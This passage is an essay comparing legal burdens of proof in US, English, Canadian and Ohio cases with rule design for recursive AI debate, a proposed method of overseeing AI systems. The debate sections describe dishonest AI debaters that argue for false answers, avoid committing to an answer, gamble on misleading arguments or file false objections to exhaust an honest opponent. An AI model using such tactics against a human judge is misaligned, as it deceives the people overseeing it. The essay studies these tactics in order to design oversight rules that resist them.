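# Burden of production and burden of persuasion in recursive debate

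## The two burdens in law, and how recursive debate works

In law, the burden of proof is a party's duty to establish a disputed fact, and it covers two separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough for the court to consider an issue. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker on that issue, and the party who bears it loses if doubt remains. The same party often carries both burdens, but different parties can carry them.

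Recursive debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check. Two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. One of them, the claimant, asserts an answer and splits it into subclaims. The other, the objector, disputes one of the subclaims. The claimant then splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until what remains is small enough for the judge to decide directly. Nobody checks the whole argument, so a lot depends on what the objector has to supply before the debate turns to a particular subclaim, and on who loses if the judge is still unsure at the end. Courts settle the first question with the burden of production and the second with the burden of persuasion, and they have had far longer to learn how such rules go wrong.

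### Production, persuasion and the standard of proof

A footnote in the US Supreme Court patent case *Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Limited Partnership* (2011) defines both burdens. The burden of persuasion specifies which party loses if the evidence is balanced, and the burden of production specifies which party must come forward with evidence at various stages of the litigation. Lawyers have used "burden of proof" for both, and occasionally for the standard of proof. A Harvard Law Review comment on the case, *Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Ltd. Partnership* (2011), defines that standard as the degree of certainty to which a party must convince the fact-finder. In most US civil suits the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is more demanding, and proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, is more demanding still.

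The i4i suit shows why the standard of proof needs a separate name from the burden of persuasion. i4i sued Microsoft for infringing its patent on a method of editing documents. Microsoft replied that the patent was invalid because i4i had sold a program containing the invention more than a year before applying for the patent. The Patent Act puts the burden of persuasion on the challenger, and Microsoft accepted this in its own proposed jury instruction. The parties disagreed about how sure the jury had to be. The program's source code no longer existed, so the evidence was largely the testimony of its two inventors, who said that the program did not use the key invention. With so little evidence, the choice between "more likely than not" and "clear and convincing" could easily decide the case. The Court held Microsoft to the higher standard.

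The judge enforces the burden of production. If a party offers too little evidence for any reasonable jury to find for it on an issue, the judge rules against it on that issue. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, decides as fact-finder whether a party has met the burden of persuasion. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), an employment case, the Supreme Court explained that a judge ruling on production takes the evidence as true and asks only whether it would permit the finding that the party wants. The judge does not consider whether the witness is believable, because this ruling comes before anyone weighs credibility.

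### An employment discrimination suit

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids US employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Direct evidence of motive is often missing. Since *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), courts have used a three-step process for suits that rest on circumstantial evidence. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court explained which burden applies at each step.

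The department had hired Burdine in 1972 as an accounting clerk in a job-training division and promoted her within months. When her supervisor resigned she applied for a vacant post as project director. It stayed empty for six months and then went to a man from another division. The department's executive director also cut the division's staff, dismissing Burdine and two others and keeping a man as its only professional employee. At trial he testified that the three people he had dismissed did not work well together, and the trial judge accepted this. The appeals court reversed the finding on her dismissal. It held that an employer must prove its lawful reasons by a preponderance of the evidence, and must also prove with objective evidence that the people it preferred were better qualified. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements. On its account, a suit of this kind runs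 as follows:

1. The employee makes an initial showing, which lawyers call a prima facie case. She proves that she applied for an available job, that she was qualified, and that the employer turned her down in circumstances which suggest discrimination. The Court described this as "not onerous". It eliminates the most common innocent explanations and creates a presumption: once she has established these facts, an employer who offers no explanation loses.
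2. The employer produces evidence of a lawful reason. The evidence must be admissible, so an argument by counsel or a line in the written answer to the complaint will not do, and the reason must be clear and reasonably specific. The employer does not have to persuade anyone that this was its real reason.
3. The presumption drops out, and the employee has to persuade the fact-finder that the employer intentionally discriminated. She can do this directly, with evidence of motive, or indirectly, by showing that the employer's explanation does not deserve belief. The evidence from her initial showing still counts.

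The burden of persuasion stays with the employee throughout. All that passes to the employer is a duty to come forward with something.

The appeals court had worried that an employer who need only state a reason could make one up. Justice Powell, who wrote the opinion in *Burdine*, thought the danger was small. A specific reason gives the employee something to attack. The employer still wants to win, so it will normally try to prove its explanation even though it has no duty to. The employee can also get evidence through discovery, the compulsory exchange of information before trial, and from the files of the federal agency that investigates such complaints. These safeguards make a false reason easier to expose, though no harder to invent, and they help only an employee who has the means to expose it.

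### What *Hicks* and *Ames* settled

Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, lost his job in 1984 after a run of disciplinary actions that began soon after new managers arrived. The trial judge disbelieved the employer's reasons. The employer had overlooked similar or worse violations by Hicks's colleagues, and his supervisor had manufactured the quarrel that led to his dismissal. Hicks still lost, because the judge found that he had proved a campaign to get rid of him but not that its motive was racial rather than personal.

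The appeals court rejected this result because it thought an employee who disproves every reason the employer offers should win. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that a false explanation still satisfies the burden of production, because that burden does not require the fact-finder to believe the explanation. The presumption then disappears and does not return if the fact-finder rejects the explanation. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, accepted that "perjury may purchase the defendant a chance at the factfinder". He added that an employer who lies risks court sanctions and prosecution for perjury, but does not automatically lose the discrimination suit.

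The dissenters objected that an employee would now have to refute every lawful reason a fact-finder might discover in the record, including reasons the employer never gave. Scalia replied that an employer states its reasons through its evidence, so there is no separate list of official reasons to which a court could confine it. He answered the objection about procedure better than the one about fairness, because Hicks lost to an explanation, personal dislike, that was not among the reasons the trial judge had rejected.

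The Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) concerned the other end of the process, where the employee must show enough to open the issue. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that a state agency had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. A lesbian got the job she had applied for, and a gay man got the one she had lost. The lower courts ended her suit at the initial showing because, as a member of a majority group, she also needed evidence of "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this extra requirement because Title VII protects "any individual", so courts can't require more of some plaintiffs than of others. Justice Jackson also repeated in her opinion that the burden of persuasion always remains with the employee,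 although earlier cases had called the scheme "burden-shifting".

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed with the result and went on to criticise the three-step scheme itself, which in his view judges had invented without any basis in the statute. He had four complaints about its use at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a suit before trial because the parties have no genuine dispute of fact:

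- The scheme asks for too much. An employee facing summary judgment needs only enough evidence to create a genuine dispute, whereas the three steps speak of "proving" things by a preponderance.
- It leaves out some ways of winning. Under the statute an employee can succeed if discrimination was one motive among several, yet the last step has her show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext.
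- It obliges courts to maintain an artificial line between direct and circumstantial evidence.
- It has caused a great deal of confusion among judges.

In effect, the complaint about asking for too much is that courts have been using the language of persuasion at a stage that concerns only production. If Thomas is right, US judges are still mixing up the two burdens half a century after *McDonnell Douglas*. The criticism comes from more than one wing of the judiciary. *Antidiscrimination Advocates Should Welcome Thomas's Overture*, a Bloomberg Law opinion piece, lists Justice Kavanaugh and the liberal-leaning appeals judges Diane Wood and Denny Chin among the critics. The majority in *Ames* assumed that the scheme applies at summary judgment but did not decide the question.

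### How recursive debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They started from the observation that people can often judge an answer they could not have produced. When a question is too hard for people to judge the answer, a second AI system could point out flaws in it, but people may be unable to judge these criticisms, which may themselves be flawed. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches something a person can judge.

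Under the basic rules, two systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making brief statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on a claim, which they call empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

The simplest example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice says Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is a tree of every relevant point and counterpoint, but the debate follows only one branch, so it never covers the beaches or the weather. A debater who switches arguments loses, so Alice can't drop Alaska halfway through and propose Hawaii. If both sides choose their points well,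 the branch is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game of Go between two professionals gives an amateur some evidence about which of them is stronger.

The recursion is easier to see in another of their examples, counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15. (There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.) She has to split the claim into two counts that add up to seven, so she says four for 0 to 7, which is true, and three for 8 to 15, which is false. Bob picks 8 to 15. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks 12 to 15. She now says one for 12 and 13 and one for 14 and 15. Bob picks 14 and 15, Alice says that 15 is the prime, and Bob picks 15. The judge checks whether 15 is prime and finds that it is three times five, so Alice loses.

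The judge has checked four sums and one number. The method works because if a total is false but its parts add up to it, at least one part must be false, so Bob can keep picking a false part until he reaches a single false number. When Alice tells the truth, Bob has no false part to pick. Doubling the range adds only one choice, so a claim about the first 1,048,576 numbers needs 20 choices.

More generally, let the width *q* be the number of subclaims at each split and the depth *d* the number of splits before the judge decides. A full defence of the claim covers qᵈ final claims. On a single path, the objector chooses a subclaim *d* times and the judge rules on one final claim. With a width of 10 and a depth of 3, a full defence covers 1,000 final claims, while a single path takes three choices from ten subclaims each. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* compares this narrowing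 to factored cognition, in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time.

Irving and colleagues also put the saving in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI system supplies a solution for H to check, the reach extends to the class NP. With two opposed systems, Alice wins exactly when

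∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(question, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, when she has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on until H accepts. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, this covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The authors present this as an analogy. It assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs, and people are not that kind of judge.

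### Two ways for a rule on objections to fail

A debate is short only if the objector has to choose which subclaim to dispute. If it could lose on one subclaim and move to the next, a dishonest objector could, with almost no effort, make an honest claimant defend all 1,000 final claims. If the judge needs five minutes for each, confirming a correct answer would take 83 hours. The 2018 rule that a debater who switches arguments loses guards against this.

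Even on a single path, the honest side may need enormous computation to answer each point. The 2018 theorem does not address this problem, because its debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff against any opponent strategy, even when its own computing time is bounded.

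The opposite failure is that errors pass. If objections are limited in number or difficult to make, the objector has to know where to look. If one of the 1,000 claims is false and the objector cannot tell which, guessing at each of the three splits reaches it in one debate out of 1,000 on average. Requiring the objector to point to the error also protects a dishonest debater whose argument has a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate.

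Errors can also pass, though less obviously, when a debater has not committed to anything definite. The only experiment in the 2018 paper is relevant here. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed a few of its pixels to a judge, a simple image classifier that could not see the rest. The first program argued for the true digit and the second for a false one. In one version, the second program had to name its digit at the start. In the other, it won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

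| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar uncommitted | Honest side wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, requiring the liar to name its false answer in advance raised the honest side's win rate by about 25 percentage points. This was a narrow test, with digits, a machine judge, and debaters that chose their moves by tree search with full access to that judge. It had no subclaims, so it provides little evidence about recursion. The dissenters in *Hicks* feared that employers could win on an explanation they never had to put forward. A liar that doesn't have to commit to an answer is in much the same position, and the experiment measures its advantage in at least one setting.

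### Four questions to ask of any rule

Courtroom procedure and debate protocols use different vocabularies, but four questions apply to both. The 2018 proposal answers some of them better than others.

To open an issue, an employer answering a Title VII suit needs admissible evidence of a specific reason for its action. An objector in the 2018 version of debate needs only a statement, though it matters where the objector places the mistake. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the objector says that a particular lemma on page 1729 is the *first* mistake. The objector thereby accepts everything before that lemma and cannot go on rejecting one line after another.

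In a discrimination suit, the employee bears the burden of persuasion. In a criminal case involving self-defence, one side may have to raise the issue and the other to disprove it. Under the 2018 debate rules, the judge picks a winner, for instance the debater who said the most useful true thing, but there is no default for a judge who is left in doubt. Prime counting does not need a default, because a number such as 15 is either prime or not, but most questions people would want to ask an AI system are less clear-cut.

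**What happens when an objection fails?** An employer does not lose the suit just because its explanation fails. In the 2018 debate, an objector who fails loses the debate, since the only outcomes are a win and a loss. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates (2026)* points out that the 2018 paper mentions this zero-sum feature without formally analysing the game. Irving and colleagues did see one drawback, which is that a debater who is already losing may gamble on a misleading argument because it has nothing more to lose. They suggested that the judge could instead give graded scores between −1 and 1, which would penalise a gamble that worsens the debater's average result, but this makes the judge's task harder.

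After *Hicks*, an employer that discriminated can escape liability if the employee shows that its stated reason was false but cannot prove that discrimination was the real one. In debate, a false claim stands if the objector cannot find the flaw or the judge cannot follow the objection. A debater with a sound claim can also lose if it rests on many weak pieces of evidence, because an objector can always find one that looks bad by itself, and under the 2018 rules one bad point is enough to lose. Irving and colleagues proposed that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an objector could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. They thought experiments would be needed to show whether people can judge such debates.

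## Self-defence in criminal trials: who must raise it and who must disprove it

A defendant who raises self-defence in an English criminal court only has to point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This rule favours the defendant even more than the rule in discrimination suits favours the employer, who has to produce a reason for its decision but never has to prove it. Few legal issues are so much easier to raise than to answer. An AI debate would have much the same rule if the objector could dispute any step with a little evidence and the claimant then had to remove every doubt about it.

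### The evidential burden in England

English lawyers call the burden of production the evidential burden. Suppose a woman on trial for murder says that the dead man attacked her first. The judge puts self-defence to the jury only if there is enough evidence of this for them to consider. The jury must then acquit her unless the prosecution makes them sure that she was not defending herself.

Lord Bingham, giving the leading speech in the House of Lords in *Sheldrake v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2004), said that an evidential burden is not a burden of proof, because it only requires a party to raise an issue fit for the fact-finder to consider. The accused does not have to prove self-defence. Once she has raised it, the defence fails only if the prosecution convinces the jury that she did not act in self-defence.

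The distinction mattered in *Sheldrake* because of the presumption of innocence, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The Lords considered two statutes that required the accused to prove a defence, one on being drunk in charge of a car and the other on membership of a banned organisation. They let the drink-driving rule stand, but a majority read the terrorism rule as imposing only an evidential burden, which English courts regard as compatible with the presumption.

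The evidential burden exists so that the prosecution does not have to disprove every imaginable defence. In *Bratty v Attorney-General for Northern Ireland* (1961), Lord Morris warned that not every "facile mouthing of some easy phrase of excuse" amounts to an explanation. *R v Acott* (1997) is an example of a defence with too little evidence to put before the jury. Acott, on trial for murdering his mother, said that she had been hurt in a fall. The medical evidence pointed to a sustained attack, possibly by someone who had lost his self-control, so his lawyers argued on appeal that the jury should have considered provocation. The House of Lords rejected this argument because nothing in the case, including the prosecution's evidence, showed what his mother might have said or done to provoke him. Evidence of provocation could have come from any source.

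### How much evidence is enough: Canada's "air of reality"

Canadian courts have described the threshold in more detail, asking whether a defence has an "air of reality". The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Her Majesty the Queen v. Jacques Cinous* (2002), cited as *R v Cinous*. The trial judge asks whether a properly instructed jury, acting reasonably, could acquit if it believed the evidence. As in US civil suits, the judge leaves credibility to the jury. The same test applies to all defences, and the accused bears only an evidential burden. For self-defence, the accused need only raise a reasonable doubt, as the Yukon Court of Appeal's *R. v. Wiebe* (2007) confirms, and the Crown must disprove the defence.

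Cinous shot a companion in the back of the head at a petrol station. He said he believed the men he was travelling with were planning to kill him. The trial judge let the jury consider self-defence, and the jury convicted him. An appeals court ordered a new trial because of mistakes in the judge's instructions on the defence. The Supreme Court restored the conviction because the majority thought the jury should never have considered self-defence. In the majority's view, even if everything Cinous said was true, no reasonable jury could have found on the evidence that he had reasonable grounds for believing that killing was his only option.

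The test can therefore exclude a defence even though the judge assumes the accused's evidence is true. Each element of the defence needs support, however strong the evidence for the others. In *R. v. Pappas* (2013), a Supreme Court of Canada murder case about provocation, the victim's threat to the accused's mother gave minimal support to the objective element of the defence, but the subjective element had none. Chief Justice McLachlin acknowledged that the line is a fine one, because the accused needs more than "some" or "any" evidence, yet the judge may not weigh it as a jury would.

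Where the evidence is indirect, the judge may do what the Supreme Court of Canada calls "limited weighing" and ask whether the elements of the defence can reasonably be inferred from it. The accused's bare assertions are not enough if the evidence as a whole cannot reasonably support them. A Nova Scotia judge still called *Cinous* the "go-to" case after Canada had changed its law of self-defence, so the threshold seems to have survived the change.

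### Ohio before 2019: the accused had to prove it

Ohio used to put both burdens on the accused. Earline Martin and her husband argued about grocery money on 21 July 1983. By her account he hit her on the head, and she went upstairs and later came back down with his gun, intending to get rid of it. He came at her, she lost her head, and she fired five or six shots, three of which hit and killed him. The state charged her with aggravated murder, which in Ohio meant killing purposely and "with prior calculation and design". To succeed on self-defence she had to prove three things by a preponderance of the evidence:

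- that she was not at fault in creating the situation;
- that she honestly thought she was about to be killed or badly hurt and could escape only by using force;
- that she had not violated any duty to retreat or avoid the danger.

The jury convicted Martin, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four in *Martin v. Ohio* (1987). The Constitution requires the state to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but Ohio had not made the absence of self-defence an element of murder. By then every state except Ohio and South Carolina required the prosecution to disprove self-defence once the accused had properly raised it. Justice White, writing for the majority, thought that the other states' practice did not determine what the Constitution required.

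The Court relied partly on *Leland v. Oregon* (1952), in which it had let a state impose a much heavier burden. Oregon required an accused who pleaded insanity to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Court had adopted the opposite rule for federal trials in 1895, but not as a constitutional requirement, and it upheld Oregon's rule over the dissent of Justices Frankfurter and Black.

White added in *Martin* that evidence of self-defence still counts when the jury decides whether the state has proved the crime itself. A woman who fires in panic may not have planned anything, so her evidence may create a reasonable doubt about prior calculation even if it falls well short of proving self-defence. An instruction to ignore such evidence unless it met the preponderance standard would have been unconstitutional.

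Justice Powell, who had written the opinion in *Burdine*, dissented. He objected that a jury could now convict someone of aggravated murder while reasonably doubting whether she had committed a crime at all. He also doubted that jurors could keep the two burdens apart when the same facts bear on both. Jurors told that the state must prove planning and the accused must prove a sudden danger might just compare the two stories and convict if the state's was more persuasive. White thought the instructions were clear enough. Their disagreement depends on how jurors actually handle such instructions, but neither side cited any test of this in the passages where they disagreed.

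### Ohio since 2019: the state has to disprove it

Ohio's legislature moved the burden of persuasion to the prosecution for trials from 28 March 2019 onwards. If there is evidence "that tends to support" self-defence, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused did not act in self-defence. Court News Ohio's *Shifting Burden of Proof of Self-Defense to Prosecution Applies to All Future Trials* reports a ruling that extended the change to offences committed before that date.

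In one of these cases, Kandle Messenger shot his stepbrother Richard Pack 14 times on 25 February 2019. Pack had discovered that Messenger was secretly involved with Pack's recently estranged girlfriend, and had punched him repeatedly earlier that evening. Messenger testified that Pack threatened to kill him, came back, and kept approaching him inside the house while Messenger begged him to stop. Three other adults in the house heard the shooting but did not see it. A neighbour testified that Messenger was standing alone in the yard, then strode into the house and slammed the door, and that the shots followed immediately.

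The jury received the new instruction and convicted Messenger. On appeal, he argued that the state now had the burden of production as well, because the new wording no longer said who had to present the evidence. The Supreme Court of Ohio unanimously rejected this argument in *State v. Messenger* (2022). The presumption of innocence covers the elements of the crime, but there is no presumption that the accused acted in self-defence. The accused must therefore still produce enough evidence for a rational fact-finder, viewing it in the light most favourable to him, to find every element of self-defence.

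The court described this burden as "not a heavy one" and said the state's own evidence might satisfy it. *State v. Wilson* (2024) suggests how light it is. Tyler Wilson argued with a man at a petrol station and testified that he fired a gun out of his car window to scare him off. The Supreme Court of Ohio held that this entitled him to a self-defence instruction, and that his lawyer's failure to ask for one was serious enough to reverse the judgment against him and send the case back to the trial court.

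Messenger's conviction also shows that self-defence can be easy to raise and still fail. Self-defence requires all its elements, so the prosecution can defeat it by disproving any one of them. The state argued that Messenger had started the confrontation by going inside, that Pack posed no threat at that point, and that 14 shots were far more than he needed. Raising the plea also has a drawback for the accused, because someone who says "I shot him because he was about to kill me" has usually given up saying "I didn't shoot him". But an accused whose plea fails faces no further penalty for having raised it.

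### A jury that puts the chance at 30 per cent

Suppose a jury is sure that the accused purposely killed the victim, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the killing was self-defence. Courts do not put a number on reasonable doubt, so this example sets proof beyond reasonable doubt at 95 per cent certainty. The table assumes that the accused has met the burden of production.

| Rule | Chance of self-defence needed to acquit | Verdict at 30% |
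|---|---|---|
| Accused proves it beyond reasonable doubt (as Oregon required for insanity) | 95% or more | Guilty |
| Accused proves it by a preponderance (Ohio before 2019) | More than 50% | Guilty |
| State disproves it by a preponderance (hypothetical) | 50% or more | Guilty |
| State disproves it beyond reasonable doubt (Ohio since 2019, England, Canada) | More than 5% | Not guilty |

Ohio's change of law turns a conviction into an acquittal on the same evidence when the jury thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of self-defence. Ohio moved the burden of persuasion to the state and also raised the standard of proof, and the higher standard produces the different verdict. If the state had only to disprove self-defence by a preponderance, the jury would still convict, because it would be 70 per cent sure there was no self-defence. Under that standard, who bears the burden matters only when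 the jury thinks self-defence is exactly as likely as not.

In 100 such trials, if the juries' estimates are accurate, 30 of the accused acted in self-defence and 70 did not. Juries would convict all 100 under Ohio's old rule, 30 of them wrongly, and acquit all 100 under the new rule, 70 of them wrongly. Which rule is better depends on how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, and criminal courts generally regard convicting the innocent as much worse. Even under the old rule, White's qualification means that a jury cannot convict the accused of aggravated murder if the evidence of self-defence makes it doubt that she planned the killing.

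### What it costs to put the burden on each side

Two articles on civil litigation use economics to explain where burdens should fall. In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier (1997) ask which party can settle a disputed fact more cheaply. They use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production and treat the standard of proof as a separate choice. Their model assumes that both sides know what the evidence shows, that the court will see either all of it or none of it, and that presenting it costs less than the amount at stake.

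Suppose a plaintiff says that an event X happened and has the burden of production. If the evidence shows X, she presents it and wins. If it shows the opposite, she has no reason to present it. The defendant never presents anything, because he either wins without the evidence or would lose by showing it. The cost of presenting evidence therefore arises only if X happened. If the defendant has the burden, the reverse is true and the cost arises only if X did not happen. The plaintiff should have the burden if

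P(X) × plaintiff's cost of showing X < P(not X) × defendant's cost of showing not-X.

Each probability should take account of what the court already knows. In Hay and Spier's example, X is negligence, people take proper care 90 per cent of the time, and presenting the evidence costs the plaintiff 50 per cent more than it costs the defendant. Taking the defendant's cost as 1, the two sides of the inequality are 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The plaintiff should have the burden even though her evidence costs more, because most people in the defendant's position did nothing wrong. This changes only if the facts already before the court are more than six times as likely when someone has been negligent as when nobody has. A surgical instrument left inside a patient might meet that condition, but a failed operation would not, since careful surgeons have failures too. Hay and Spier similarly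 explain the employer's duty in *Burdine* on the grounds that the employee's initial showing makes discrimination more likely and the employer can produce evidence of its own motives more cheaply.

The condition applies fairly well to self-defence. If most people on trial for violence did not act in self-defence, and the accused knows best what happened, requiring the accused to produce evidence of self-defence takes less work than requiring the state to rule it out in every trial. Ohio's statute reflected much the same reasoning when it defined an affirmative defence, which the accused has to raise, as one "peculiarly within the knowledge of the accused".

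Hay, in *Allocating the Burden of Proof* (1997), also considers the harm done by a wrong result. On his account, four things weaken the case for placing the burden on a party: a higher chance that the party is right, more expensive evidence, more at stake, and greater harm to society from a mistaken ruling against that party. For self-defence these factors conflict. The accused usually has cheaper evidence, which favours placing the burden there, but a wrongful conviction does great harm, which favours the opposite. A light burden of production is a sensible compromise. It keeps the issue out of trials in which nobody has any evidence of self-defence, and it is light enough that someone who really was defending herself should seldom fail to meet it.

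Hay also shows how putting the burden on the party who answers a claim can attract meritless claims. He begins with an argument that defendants should generally have the burden, because a plaintiff who knows her claim is false would be wasting her time in court. The argument fails if she is unsure of her claim or if the parties can settle. A defendant who would have to spend 25 to prove a claim false will pay anything up to 25 to settle, so a plaintiff may sue just to collect a settlement. An AI debate has no settlements, but an objector can profit in a similar way if each false objection uses up the claimant's time or computation.

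### Where the comparison with AI debate fails

The legal threshold works because a judge can tell what the evidence would establish if it were true. The judge in *Acott* could see that nobody had described any provocation without knowing how the mother died. A defence has few elements, and the evidence about them usually concerns things a judge understands, such as who approached whom and who had a gun.

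Recursive debate is meant for cases where the debaters understand more than the judge does. Suppose a debater objects that a lemma on page 1729 of a proof is false. If the judge assumes that the objection is true, as a court would assume the truth of the accused's evidence, then the proof as written fails, so any such objection passes the threshold. If she doesn't assume it, she has to decide whether the lemma is false, which is the question she needed the debate to answer. Even if the objector adds three pages of reasoning, she may be unable to tell whether those pages would support the objection if every line were correct.

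The rule against bare assertions has a similar problem. A court can usually compare what the accused says with other evidence, such as a wound, a neighbour's testimony or a recording. In debate, the system that makes the objection may also write all the support for it, and a long argument can look like evidence to a judge who cannot follow it. The legal rule still works when the judge can check the support herself. For example, an objector who says that 15 is not prime can point out that it is three times five. Many objections cannot be supported this way, especially the objection that a step does not follow.

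Courts can also correct their mistakes about the threshold. The Supreme Court of Canada found that the trial judge in *Cinous* should not have let the jury consider a defence, and the Supreme Court of Ohio found that Wilson's jury should have been allowed to consider one. Both courts could understand the evidence at least as well as the trial judge. If a debate judge wrongly admits or excludes an objection because she doesn't understand the subject, a second human judge may make the same mistake. If the judge can't be relied on to screen objections, the debate's rules have to discourage bad ones in some other way, such as by making the objector risk something to raise them.

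## The Carneades model: which objections need evidence

If the rules settle in advance which kinds of objection need evidence, nobody has to screen objections one at a time. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) presents a formal way of doing this, intended mainly for legal disputes. Carneades is both a mathematical model and a working computer program. It takes the arguments each side has made so far and a record of which statements anyone has questioned, and calculates which claims currently stand. It doesn't specify who speaks when or how the debate ends.

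### Three kinds of premise

Many everyday arguments follow a standard pattern, such as relying on an expert. Argumentation theorists call these patterns schemes and give each one a list of critical questions, which are the usual ways of challenging it. There are two theories about what happens when an objector asks a critical question. In one, the question alone obliges the claimant to answer, and the argument fails until the claimant does. In the other, the objector must first back the question with some evidence.

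Gordon and colleagues think each theory is right for some questions. They turn the critical questions into premises of the argument, and the type of premise determines who has to produce evidence:

- The claimant has to support an ordinary premise from the start, whether or not anyone questions it.
- An assumption holds until the objector questions it. A bare question is enough, and the claimant then has to support the assumption.
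- An exception is a circumstance that would defeat the argument. A bare question about it has no effect, because the objector has to produce evidence that the exception applies.

Once someone with authority has accepted or rejected a statement, the model follows that decision whatever the arguments were.

In Dutch and Italian civil procedure, an uncontested claim works like an assumption. If one party claims a fact and the other does not contest it, the judge must accept the fact even without evidence. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009) calls this the burden of contesting.

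### An argument from expert opinion

Suppose a claimant argues that a bridge is safe because an engineer says so. The scheme for expert opinion has six critical questions, which Gordon and colleagues classify as follows.

| Critical question | Type of premise | Who must produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is bridge safety within her field? | Ordinary premise | The claimant, even if nobody asks |
| Does what she said imply that the bridge is safe? | Ordinary premise | The claimant, even if nobody asks |
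| Is she a credible expert? | Assumption | The claimant, once the objector asks |
| Is her opinion based on evidence? | Assumption | The claimant, once the objector asks |
| Is she unreliable? | Exception | The objector |
| Do other experts disagree? | Exception | The objector |

Credibility and evidence are assumptions because experts are generally credible in their own field and usually have evidence for what they say, so the claimant need not defend either point until someone raises it. Reliability and disagreement are exceptions because the objector can get the relevant evidence more easily. An objector needs to find only one occasion on which the engineer was careless or dishonest, whereas the claimant would have to show there had never been one.

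Suppose the claimant has supported both ordinary premises, and neither side has any evidence about the engineer's reliability. The objector asks only, "Is she reliable?" The argument stands because unreliability is an exception. If the rules had instead listed "she is reliable" as an assumption, the same question would require the claimant to support it. The claimant couldn't, so the argument would fail, and so would the claim if there were no other argument for the bridge's safety. If the question about the engineer's evidence were changed to an exception, the claimant would no longer have to say what the engineer based her opinion on, and the objector would have to show that she based it on nothing.

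Gordon and colleagues call the choice between an assumption and an exception a "policy issue", and their own choices depend on the circumstances. If the engineer worked for the claimant and only the claimant could see her record, the principle about access to evidence would favour making her reliability an assumption.

### How strong the support has to be

In Carneades, an argument is defensible if all its premises hold. A statement is acceptable if the defensible arguments for and against it meet its proof standard. Whether a premise holds may depend on whether another statement is acceptable, so the calculation works through the whole network of arguments. The calculation always ends with a single answer because the network is finite and no statement may support itself, even indirectly.

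The paper illustrates the standards with a murder trial in California. The defence has accepted the ordinary premises of the murder charge, which are that there was a killing and that it was done with malice. Self-defence is an exception, so the defence has to produce evidence of it. A defence witness says the victim attacked the accused with a knife. A prosecution witness says the accused had time to run away. Nothing discredits either witness, and neither argument is stronger than the other.

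| Proof standard | What a statement needs | Is self-defence acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one defensible argument for it | Yes |
| Best argument | A defensible argument for it that outranks every defensible argument against it | No |
| Dialectical validity | At least one defensible argument for it and none against it | No |

The first witness's testimony is enough for self-defence to meet the scintilla standard, and the second witness's makes no difference. Self-defence fails under the best-argument standard because the two arguments are equally strong and the supporting argument must be stronger.

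Gordon and colleagues use a low standard for the burden of production and then change it when the burden of persuasion becomes relevant. In a civil suit, the defence would have to persuade the court of self-defence, so they apply the best-argument standard and the defence loses. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to disprove self-defence, so they add a standard under which self-defence stands unless the best argument against it outranks the best argument for it. A tie therefore favours the accused, and the murder charge fails.

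The Carneades paper doesn't claim that any of these standards matches a legal one, and it leaves "beyond reasonable doubt" for later work. The jury, or the judge in an AI debate, has to rank the arguments because the model doesn't.

### The tactical burden

A party may need to reply to an argument even though no rule requires it to. Prakken and Sartor call this the tactical burden. A party has this burden on an issue when it would probably lose that issue if the proceedings ended now. They trace the tactical burden through a similar murder trial, in which the prosecution has the burden of persuasion throughout.

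| Latest evidence | Likely result if the trial ended now | Who needs to reply |
|---|---|---|
| The prosecution proves an intentional killing | Conviction | Defence |
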